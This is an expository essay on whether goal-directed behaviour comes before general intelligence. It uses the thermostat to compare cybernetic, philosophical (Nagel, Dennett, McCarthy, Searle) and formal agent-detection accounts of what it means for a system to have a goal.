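# Does goal-directed behaviour come before general intelligence?

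## What does it mean to say that goal-directed behaviour comes first?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends towards some outcome and adjusts when something disturbs it. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature whether the window is open or shut, and a potted plant grows back towards the light after someone turns it round. General intelligence is competence at a wide range of tasks, including tasks that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the system for. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how the two relate. Some hold that a thermostat does a simple version of what a mind does, and that general intelligence developed from such behaviour or at least depends on it. Others reply that the thermostat has no real goal, or that its goal has nothing to do with intelligence.

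The disagreement appears most plainly in a short exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. In a post titled *Thoughts on the Relationship Between Life and Intelligence*, Lewis (2013) proposed that a system must have goals to be intelligent. Lewis did not expect the claim to be controversial, but readers questioned it. One asked whether a newborn baby or a sleeping adult would count as intelligent on this view. Another wondered whether goals have to be conscious, since a baby's built-in rule "if something touches the lips, start sucking" also looks like goal-fulfilling behaviour. A commenter defending the post answered that goals need no conscious choice and are "necessary but not sufficient for intelligence". The commenter gave the example of a thermostat, which has the goal of keeping a room at a constant temperature, but allowed that talk of a goal may just be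 the easiest way to predict what the thermostat does.

Another commenter objected that AI researchers do not use the word that way. In their usage, a system that only reacts to its present input is a "reflex agent", while a "goal-directed" agent models the world, predicts what will happen, and acts to bring about one future rather than another. Lewis disowned the post's ideas the following year, but the two commenters had already revealed the difficulty by using "goal" to mean different things.

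### Agent, environment, policy, reward

A few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, make the dispute easier to follow. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, describes a man, Phil, making his breakfast. When he pours milk on his cereal, Phil is the agent, the system that acts. The carton, the bowl and the rest of the kitchen are the environment, which is what he acts on. His policy is the rule that determines what he does from what he has observed, such as pouring while the milk is well below the rim and tilting the carton back when it gets close. The reward is a number the agent receives that measures how well things are going, high for a good mouthful of cereal and low for milk on the table.

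In Sutton and Barto's scheme, the agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so it may take steps that bring no immediate reward. For example, someone who wants breakfast may first have to walk to the cupboard, even though the walk itself provides no food.

The reward can come from the environment even though the pleasure of eating is Phil's own, because the line between agent and environment need not follow the skin. Sutton and Barto give the example of a component that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's controls. For that component, the rest of the robot is environment. In the same way, Phil's stomach and taste buds are outside the part of him that decides.

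Very little is needed to count as an agent in the sense used in AI. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, apply the term to anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through actuators. Even a pocket calculator would qualify, they note, since it "chooses" to display 4 when given 2 + 2, though they add that this description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Lewis treated being an agent and having goals as the same thing, but in the textbook's sense they are different, so someone can call a thermostat an agent without accepting that it has goals.

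### Reacting and predicting

The second commenter's contrast comes from the same textbook tradition, and Russell and Norvig illustrate it with an automated taxi following another car. A simple reflex agent applies the rule "if the car in front is braking, brake" using only its current input, here a single frame of video. That works when the car in front has a central brake light. On older cars, with varied arrangements of tail lights, brake lights and indicators, one frame may not show whether the car is braking, and the taxi will either brake constantly or never brake.

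A goal-based agent decides to brake in a different way. It has a world model, an internal structure it can use to predict the results of its actions, and a description of the situations it should reach or avoid. From the brake lights it infers that the car ahead will slow down, and it works out that only braking will avoid a collision. This takes more work but makes the agent more flexible. When it starts to rain, the agent updates one piece of knowledge, how well its brakes grip, and everything that depends on that knowledge changes too. Sending the taxi somewhere else requires only a new destination, whereas a reflex agent would need a new set of rules.

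But the commenter's contrast treats keeping track of the world and pursuing a goal as one ability, when an agent can have either without the other. Russell and Norvig also describe a model-based reflex agent, which remembers the previous video frame and so notices two red lights coming on together, but still picks its action by rule. It keeps track of the world without choosing among possible futures. Sutton and Barto's agents all have explicit goals, defined by the reward, but a model of the environment is optional, and the simplest agents learn purely by trying actions and repeating those that earn reward.

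AI researchers also don't all reserve the word "goal" for systems that predict. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, write that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, even if it arguably does not know them. They treat an agent's having purposes as an assumption that a modeller makes when it is useful. A police trainer may need to model a sniffer dog as pursuing a goal, while someone with a different purpose can treat the same dog as part of the environment. So the second commenter was right about the technical term "goal-based agent" but wrong about how the field uses "goal". Someone else in the thread replied similarly that the term is quite specific and need not determine how people talk about aims and purposes in general.

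An agent's good performance does not show which kind of agent it is. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, this pure reflex device is fully rational in their sense, because no other agent with the same sensors and actions can expect to score higher. If the designer changes the performance measure to subtract a point for each movement, the same machine does badly, because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

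Interfering with a behaviour reveals more about whether it is goal-directed. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest, carries on, and goes through the motions of plugging the entrance without it. The sphex wasp does a little better. She drags a paralysed caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it outside and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times without changing the plan. She corrects for the disturbance, so on the broad definition her behaviour is goal-directed at that step and the beetle's is not, but she does not work out that the plan is failing. Even in the weak sense, then, behaviour is goal-directed only relative to particular disturbances, because a system may compensate for one and not for another.

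One reader in the LessWrong thread doubted that the thermostat meets even the weak standard, because a thermostat cut off from its heater would still produce the same outputs for the same inputs, so perhaps its only "goal" is to do that. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that holding a temperature range under varied conditions is "a little bit like" wanting, and that biochemistry is full of such processes.

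Biologists face the same ambiguity. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes three kinds of statement that attribute a goal to an organism's activity. The first kind describes processes that reach an endpoint by various routes and despite disturbances, as when the body keeps the water content of blood at about 90 per cent. Students of animal cognition use a stricter sense, in which the behaviour results from a mental representation of the goal. Finally, evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as if it were a rational agent pursuing survival and reproduction, without assuming that it actually thinks this way.

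In the argument that Lewis's defender gave, "a thermostat has a goal" and "intelligence requires goals" can support calling the thermostat a rudimentary mind only if "goal" means the same in both. In the weak sense of "goal", the thermostat has one, but the requirement is so easy to meet that we learn little about intelligence from it. If a goal has to guide choice through prediction, the requirement is much more informative, but the thermostat doesn't meet it.

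### Narrow and general

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* offers a useful first approximation of the difference between narrow and general intelligence. Narrow intelligence is competence, however great, at one task or a few fixed ones, while general intelligence carries over to many tasks, including new ones. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not play draughts or drive a car. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn the other's skill, whereas a human who watches them can learn both. The human doesn't start out knowing how to build either, so general intelligence includes the ability to acquire skills as well as the skills already acquired. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether human intelligence is truly general, since people are much better at some mental tasks than at others. They claim only that it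 applies far more widely than the intelligence of other animals.

Here, "narrow" and "general" refer to a system's breadth. Popular accounts of AI often use them to describe its level of performance instead. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the usual story, in which AI is "narrow" as long as it is inferior to humans and becomes "general" when it matches them. Deep Blue shows the problem with this usage, because it was better at chess than any human but could do nothing else. Formal definitions differ on how wide a general system's range must be and how to measure it.

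### Three kinds of priority

To say that goal-directed behaviour "comes before" general intelligence can mean that it exists earlier, that it helps to produce general intelligence, or that general intelligence presupposes it. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Temporal priority is the claim that goal-directed systems existed before generally intelligent ones. Evidence that organisms corrected their course long before any had wide-ranging competence would confirm it, and a generally intelligent system older than every goal-directed one would refute it. The claim must specify which history it is about. In the history of household devices the order is reversed, because people were generally intelligent well before they built thermostats. A thermostat can be an analogy for an early stage of mind, but minds did not descend from thermostats.

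Causal priority is the claim that goal-directed behaviour helped to produce general intelligence. Silver and colleagues offer a bold version for reward in a 2021 passage that opens the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and that reward is therefore "enough" to drive behaviour that shows them. A causal claim gains support if systems under pressure to reach goals become general while otherwise similar systems do not, and it fails if removing that pressure makes no difference. A general intelligence that arose without goal pursuit would count against the claim that goal pursuit is necessary, but not against the claim that it is enough.

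Conceptual priority is the claim that one cannot say what general intelligence is without referring to goals. This is the most natural reading of Lewis's thesis and of the account in *Artificial Intelligence*, also by Poole and Mackworth, according to which an agent acts intelligently when, among other things, its actions suit its circumstances and its goals. An adequate definition that doesn't rely on goals would refute the claim, as would a coherent description of a general intelligence that has none. But as the vacuum cleaner example shows, a definition may need some standard of success without needing the system itself to hold that standard, so we also have to ask whose goal the definition presupposes.

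A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Simple goal pursuit might be older than general intelligence without having led to it or being part of its definition. Someone can also accept the causal claim and reject the conceptual one, by holding that goal pursuit helped general intelligence develop but isn't part of what it is, just as wooden scaffolding helps builders make a stone arch that then stands without it. The reverse combination is possible too. A debtor must have a creditor, but the two come into being together when the loan is made. Similarly, goals could be part of the concept of intelligence without having existed before it.

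These claims are not fully independent. A cause cannot come after its effect, so if goal-directed behaviour is a cause of general intelligence, it must have been present when general intelligence began to form. This does not require a long earlier period with goals and no intelligence, because the two might have developed together, each contributing to the other. Similarly, if intelligence requires goals by definition, no intelligent system can predate the first system with goals, though they might be the same system.

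The three claims also change with the definition of "goal". On the broad definition, a bacterium swimming towards more oxygen, which Okasha reports as one of the biologist Ernst Mayr's examples, is a candidate for early goal pursuit. If having a goal requires an agent to predict the results of its actions and choose among them, the candidates are systems with a world model. Many people would call such systems intelligent to some degree, so it is harder to argue that their goals came first.

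## Does a thermostat have a goal?

A simple house thermostat turns on the heater when the air around it falls below 70°F and the air conditioner when the air rises above 74°F. Between those temperatures it does nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, describe a sensor made from a strip of two different metals welded together. One metal expands more than the other when heated, so the strip's curvature changes with the temperature. The strip trips the heater's switch at one curvature and the air conditioner's at another. No part of the device needs to store the number 70 or calculate how warm the room is.

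Suppose it is winter, the room is at 71°F, and someone opens a window. The room loses heat faster, and when it drops below 70°F the strip switches the heater on. The heater goes off once the room warms, but the cold air soon brings it on again, so it runs more often while the temperature stays close to 70°F. This is negative feedback, in which the measured gap between the actual state and the target state drives the action that closes it. It works only within limits, because on a cold enough night, with the window wide open, the heater can run without a break and the room will still get colder.

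This kind of correction can make its causes hard to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a researcher who collects statistics on houses without knowing about thermostats. Within a single winter, she finds that cold weather barely affects the indoor temperature and that houses burning more gas are no warmer. In summer, houses burn far less gas and are warmer, at around 74°F, so she might conclude that burning gas makes houses colder. She would learn more by disconnecting a heater and watching what happened.

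Now suppose the sensor sticks at 67°F. The heater comes on and stays on. The room passes 74°F and keeps getting hotter, but the air conditioner never starts, because the strip never bends into the shape that would start it. A person watching the dial would expect the reading to rise and soon suspect a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a thermostat does not predict the results of its actions, search for actions with better results, or learn from what happens.

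### A fixed end and varying means

William James proposed a test for cases like this, which is whether something changes its path to reach the same end when an obstacle blocks it. The test appears in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings fly towards a magnet as if they loved it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never go round it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a jar of water. If another jar, turned upside down, blocks the way up, the bubbles stay lodged beneath it, while the frog searches until it finds a way round the rim.

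James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, to be the mark of a mind. Physiologists debated how much of an animal's body meets this standard, and he described an experiment they cited. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes the acid off. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Some physiologists concluded that even the spinal cord acts for a purpose, since a trigger mechanism would only have moved the stump.

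The thermostat does only part of what James asks. Like Romeo, it keeps a fixed end through disturbances such as changes in the weather. It also has two means, heating and cooling, but it doesn't choose between them the way the frog changes feet, because each has its own trigger. If the heater breaks down at 68°F, the thermostat, like the filings, uses no other means and goes on signalling for heat.

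According to James, intelligent agents are different because the idea of an end that does not yet exist helps determine what they do. A purely behavioural account of purpose must leave that idea out.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known behavioural account is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. It set out to classify behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs alone, ignoring how the object works inside. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would estimate where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

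They begin with a very broad definition, on which behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and then narrow it by a series of divisions:

| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition | A homing torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel is not |
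| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way | A homing torpedo has feedback; a snake's strike is too fast for it |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object responds to where its target will be | A cat chasing a mouse predicts; an amoeba following a stimulus does not |

Predictions can be of different orders. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it has to anticipate only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction because they have to anticipate the stone's path as well. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires a still higher order. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that a bloodhound following a trail does not predict at all, because it can judge only distance by smell, not how its quarry is moving through time.

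They reserve the word "teleological", which traditionally means directed to an end, for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They also suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires such feedback, which is hard to reconcile with their category of purposeful behaviour without it. They reason that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. A snake has to see the frog before it strikes, even if nothing it sees during the strike can change the movement. But information that arrives only before a movement cannot correct errors in it, so it is not feedback by their own definition.

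"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes behaviour as passive when an object only controls energy that comes from elsewhere, as a thermostat's metal strip does by itself. If the heater and its fuel count as part of the object, the whole system is active, purposeful, controlled by feedback and non-predictive, which puts it in the same class as the amoeba. This partly answers the LessWrong reader who doubted that a thermostat cut off from its heater has a goal, because on the 1943 account the goal belongs to the whole heating system, and the thermostat is only one part of it.

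### The stone, the pendulum and the ball in the bowl

Many objects reliably end up in one place without having a goal, so an account of purpose has to exclude them. A falling stone is fairly easy to exclude, because the pull on it is practically the same whether it has one metre or ten left to fall, so the remaining distance does not control what it does. If it lands on a ledge, it stays there. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would begin to describe a rolling object as behaving as if it "wanted" to reach the bottom of a mountain if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on the way.

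A pendulum is harder to exclude because its error does control its movement. If a bob of mass *m* hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of *mg* sin θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The force is zero at the bottom and grows as the bob moves away. Friction eventually brings the bob to rest at the bottom. A ball pushed up any side of a bowl likewise rolls back, overshoots a little and settles.

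The 1943 scheme can exclude both, but only through its first division, which separates active from passive behaviour. The ball's behaviour is passive because the energy that brings it back came from the push. When a cold draught enters a house, the heater burns fuel that the draught did not supply, so its behaviour is active. This difference is real, but it has nothing to do with feedback, which the scheme uses to define teleological behaviour.

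The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to find a condition that would deal with such cases. He began with two features of goal-directed systems, which Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever might keep it from the goal. Nagel's main example was the regulation of water in the blood. When the proportion of water changes, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove it and the muscles adjust how fast they release it, which restores the balance.

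But the ball in the bowl is also plastic and persistent. Nagel recognised that if every such system counted, almost every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless. He therefore also required the variables governing the system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this test because its angle determines the force on it, so a bob at ten degrees is always pulled towards the centre. A thermostat passes because the laws of nature allow a room to be at 60°F with the heater off, and only the thermostat's wiring connects the temperature to the heater.

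Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that rise as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can be in any position at any engine speed. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes called Nagel's requirements reasonable.

Bedau argues that no reading of the independence condition works. If it requires only that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, since its length varies with both air temperature and gravity. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob passes when a magnet is placed under it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Requiring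 the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones also fails, because the two balance in a working goal-directed system.

Nagel's final version allows for that balance, provided that the system's own organisation, and not just the laws of nature, produces it, which is why dismantling the governor matters. Bedau replies that if we smash the bowl, the marble no longer returns to the centre. Its return therefore also depended on how the parts were arranged, so the marble and bowl pass the test.

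Combining Nagel's condition with the 1943 requirement that the object supply its own energy would exclude the marble and the magnetic pendulum and keep the heating system, but it would also let in a candle flame. The flame burns its own wax, and it returns to upright after a draught bends it, but stops doing so if someone removes the wick. Few people would say that the flame has the goal of being upright.

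Bedau traces the failure to the attempt to define goals without reference to value. His criticism also applies to faulty devices. If a thermostat's sensor sticks and the heating stays on, the house warms until it loses heat as fast as it gains it, perhaps at 95°F. If someone opens a window and later shuts it, the house returns to 95°F. Judged only by the temperature it settles at and returns to, the broken system has a goal of 95°F, but we want to say that it is failing to keep the house at 70°F.

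### Taylor's objections and the missing goal

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions that the 1943 scheme rests on. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, he noted, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also objected that Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with something else, without saying what a correlation is. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. A clockwork toy that runs across the floor until it hits the skirting board ends in a definite spatial relationship to the board, but it wasn't trying to get there.

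Taylor's more serious objection was that it is hard to say which outcome is an inanimate object's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. We say the thermostat aims at 70°F, and not at burning gas or wearing out its switch, because we know why people buy thermostats.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. They also gave an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices: a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it.

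The example works against anyone who thinks a machine cannot behave purposefully at all. The man has the same reason to jump out of the way in both cases, and he can predict the car's next turn by the same reasoning. But the example assumes an answer to Taylor's question, because we are given the purpose at the start. A driver who wanted only to frighten the man might steer exactly the same way until the last moment. With a human driver, there is a further fact about whether he intends to hit the man or only frighten him. To say the same of the machine, we would have to look at how its controls work, which the behavioural method rules out.

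Taylor made a related point in a rejoinder, arguing that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to learn their purposes. He preferred an account based on belief and desire, in a broad sense of belief that includes a man's unspoken assumption that his chair will hold him. He also noted that Perry had discussed a thesis nearly identical to the cybernetic one in 1917, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among its examples. Perry provisionally defined a purposeful action as one determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation, which a thermostat would not meet, as the stuck sensor shows.

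Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) lists the philosopher Israel Scheffler among the main critics of the cybernetic approach. Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal object, which is that people can search for things that do not exist. An explorer may spend years looking for a lost city that nobody ever built. He clearly has a goal, but he receives no signals from the city, and there is no distance between him and it for feedback to reduce. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up, and concludes that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness.

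One reply is to place the goal inside the agent. Okasha suggests that some goal-directed systems represent their goal internally, compare it with their actual state, and act to reduce the difference. On this view, the explorer has a representation of the city, which can exist even if the city does not. This solves the problem by giving up the claim that purpose is visible in behaviour alone.

Scheffler's objection is fairly easy to answer for the thermostat, because its target is a temperature and not an object. The strip trips the switch below 70°F even if the room has never been at 70°F. Whether the position of the switch represents 70°F, or merely causes the heater to start there, depends on what counts as representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead asks whether treating the device as having beliefs and desires helps us predict it.

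### Whose goal is the set point?

Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished between a purpose that someone has for a machine and one that is part of how the machine works. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not move towards any final condition. A soldier can use a gun to hit a target, but the gun works the same way when fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because searching for a target is part of how it works. By that standard, keeping the temperature steady is part of how a thermostat works, while keeping people comfortable is a purpose that people have for it.

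Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish what a machine does from what its designers do. The engineer who designed the thermostat predicted what would happen if the heater came on at 70°F and chose the parts accordingly, while the thermostat only switches the heater on and off. They compare this with Deep Blue, whose engineers wanted to beat Kasparov for scientific fame and promotion at IBM. The engineers left the search through possible chess moves to Deep Blue, which did not want them to become famous.

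An experiment can distinguish the two goals. A lamp placed beside the thermostat may keep the strip at 72°F, and the heater off, while the rest of the room falls to 60°F. The designer's aim of keeping the occupants warm has failed, but the feedback loop is working normally, because it regulates only the temperature of the strip.

Okasha discusses a natural case with the same structure, from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant, as experiments with artificial lamps can show. But the behaviour benefits them for another reason, probably because it helps them avoid predators, which Okasha thinks more likely than Wright's suggestion that it gives them a steady oxygen supply. The plankton respond to light because light usually varies with something that matters to their survival.

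The thermostat's goal could be its own even though a designer put it there. Natural selection set the temperature at which the human body regulates itself, and that regulation still belongs to the body. A better reason to deny that the goal is the thermostat's own is that the thermostat has no stake in the result. A person whose temperature control fails may die, but a freezing house does the thermostat no harm. If Bedau is right that goals involve value, a 70°F room is valuable to the people living there, not to the thermostat. A reader who doesn't think that goals involve value can still say that the thermostat has a goal of its own, but that goal concerns the metal strip inside it.

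### What feedback explains

The feedback account removed one old objection to talk of purposes in nature. A goal lies in the future, so explaining behaviour by its goal seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. But a thermostat switches on the heater in response to the current temperature, so the future warm room doesn't have to cause anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues could therefore describe behaviour as goal-directed while treating the system as fully deterministic.

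The account also suggested testable explanations. If a machine steering towards a moving light corrects too strongly, it overshoots, then overcorrects the other way, swinging wider each time until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient can sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings wider and wider until the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison is useful whether or not the machine has a goal in the same sense as the patient.

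Feedback works less well as a definition of having a goal. The ball in the bowl suggests that correcting an error is not enough, and the explorer's search suggests that feedback from the goal is not always necessary. Okasha reports that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought feedback only makes goal-directed processes more precise, and that their essential feature is an evolved program that starts them. Nagel objected that this criterion is too broad, because the knee reflex is also programmed. Okasha doubts that genomes are programs in the required sense.

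A thermostat has a goal on the broad definition, but having a goal does not imply wide competence. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) ranks feedback-controlled behaviour by its order of prediction, and speculates that humans may differ from other mammals partly in being capable of much higher orders. Better prediction would not make a thermostat general, however. A thermostat that used the weather forecast to start heating before a cold front arrived would waste less gas and keep a steadier temperature, but it could still only heat and cool a house.

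## Is having a goal a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Daniel Dennett approached this question through prediction. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that the system will work as its designer intended.

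All three stances work for a thermostat set to 70°F in a room at 65°F. A physicist could calculate how far the metal strip bends at 65°F and see that it trips the heater's switch. Someone who knows nothing about metals, but knows what thermostats are for, could make the same prediction. Someone taking the intentional stance could say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 70°F, believes it is colder, and will therefore turn on the heater.

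On Dennett's view, we are justified in saying that a system has beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it will do. How much it helps depends on what other ways we have of predicting it. Nobody can work out from physics whether a colleague will come to a meeting on Thursday, but if she wants to keep her job and believes that the meeting matters, she will probably be there. For a stone in flight, however, Newton's laws predict the path directly. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola.

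Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They treat it as a borderline case because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. One is a rule for reacting, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the other is a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

The intentional stance also makes better sense of a faulty thermostat. If the sensor sticks at 67°F and the house settles at 95°F, we can say that the thermostat wants 70°F but keeps heating because it falsely believes the room is at 67°F, so it is failing to reach its goal. An observer who looks only at where the temperature settles might instead take 95°F to be the goal. However, a device that wanted the house as hot as possible, and had no false beliefs, would behave in exactly the same way as the faulty thermostat.

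### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to say a thermostat has beliefs. For McCarthy, saying that a machine believes something is legitimate if it tells us the same about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought such descriptions were most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, like thermostats, and most useful for those whose structure we hardly know.

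McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off one degree above the setting, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no opinions about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. Nor, he added, need we suppose it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase is part of our language, not of the thermostat.

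McCarthy judged the beliefs ascribed to a system by whether they are consistent, whether they come from observation or follow from other beliefs, and whether the system does what it believes will achieve its goals. He also preferred descriptions with fewer beliefs. This rules out beliefs for stones, because a stone never changes or does anything, and we can account for that without beliefs. He did not think complexity was what mattered, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is harder to say what a car believes or wants.

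McCarthy admitted that describing a single thermostat as having beliefs brings only a "modest intellectual benefit". The description is more helpful for thermostats as a class, because one may measure temperature with a metal strip and another with an electronic sensor, yet both "believe" that the room is too cold in the same conditions. McCarthy also found the language useful when the upstairs of his house became too hot. One possibility was that the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

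The philosopher John Searle thought that all such talk was metaphorical. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that we say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to extend to them our own intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about things. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood German a little and Chinese not at all, but he thought his adding machine understood nothing because it was not the sort of thing that understands. In an account reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle says he asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed and admired his courage in naming the three beliefs.

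McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he was not claiming that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He thought we should speak of beliefs only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, a parent can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We would not need numbers if we only dealt with empty sets and single objects, but a theory of numbers still has to include 0 and 1.

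The candle shows that the description is useful, which Searle could accept while still calling it a metaphor. McCarthy's test of legitimacy is harder to pass. If we learn that a woman believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to shut the window, fetch a jumper or complain, depending on what else she wants, whereas we can expect a thermostat with the same belief only to signal for heat. McCarthy would answer that we should consider mental qualities one at a time, and not refuse to ascribe one because others are missing. That is reasonable, but it means "believes" conveys much less about the thermostat than about the woman.

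### Is an agent or a device the simpler explanation?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer sees a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation describes directly which outputs follow which inputs. In an "agent" explanation, the observer assumes that the system has a particular goal and chooses outputs that serve it, perhaps with some mistakes.

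The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability. Within each kind, every possible explanation has a weight, and the observer takes the weighted average of the probabilities that these explanations gave to the outputs that actually occurred. If *A* is the average for agents and *D* the average for devices, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

In the most general version, an explanation that takes *n* bits to write down has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose that a thermostat's best device explanation and best agent explanation both fit perfectly, both take 20 bits, and outweigh all the others. Then *A* and *D* are equal, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half.

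If the goal takes ten bits fewer to state than the rule, the odds in favour of an agent are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Orseau and colleagues give the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a strong case for taking the intentional stance. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. On this account, a purely reactive system can be a clear example of an agent.

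They tested the method in a simulated grid where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device responds only to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. For example, it might go straight until it meets a wall and then always turn left, so it follows the walls. An agent heads for one of the balloons. The method classified some paths as produced by devices and others as produced by agents. A triangle that changed which balloon it was heading for still counted as an agent if it did so rarely.

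The result depends on how the observer weights the explanations. If only length matters, a device explanation can include a general program for finding the best way to reach any goal, so it never needs to be longer than the goal plus that program. This limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute. But if agents are exempt from that penalty, nearly everything may look like an agent, so they propose penalising the length of goals twice as heavily. They accept that the answer is relative to the observer and call the probability subjective.

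### What if the heater cooled the room?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found two problems with this approach. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as one choice between on and off, the rule is already so short that stating a goal cannot shorten it. The approach also considers only what a system actually does, and a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as it would if it had chosen its size to stop the water.

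One definition counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. But a firm would probably change its prices if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

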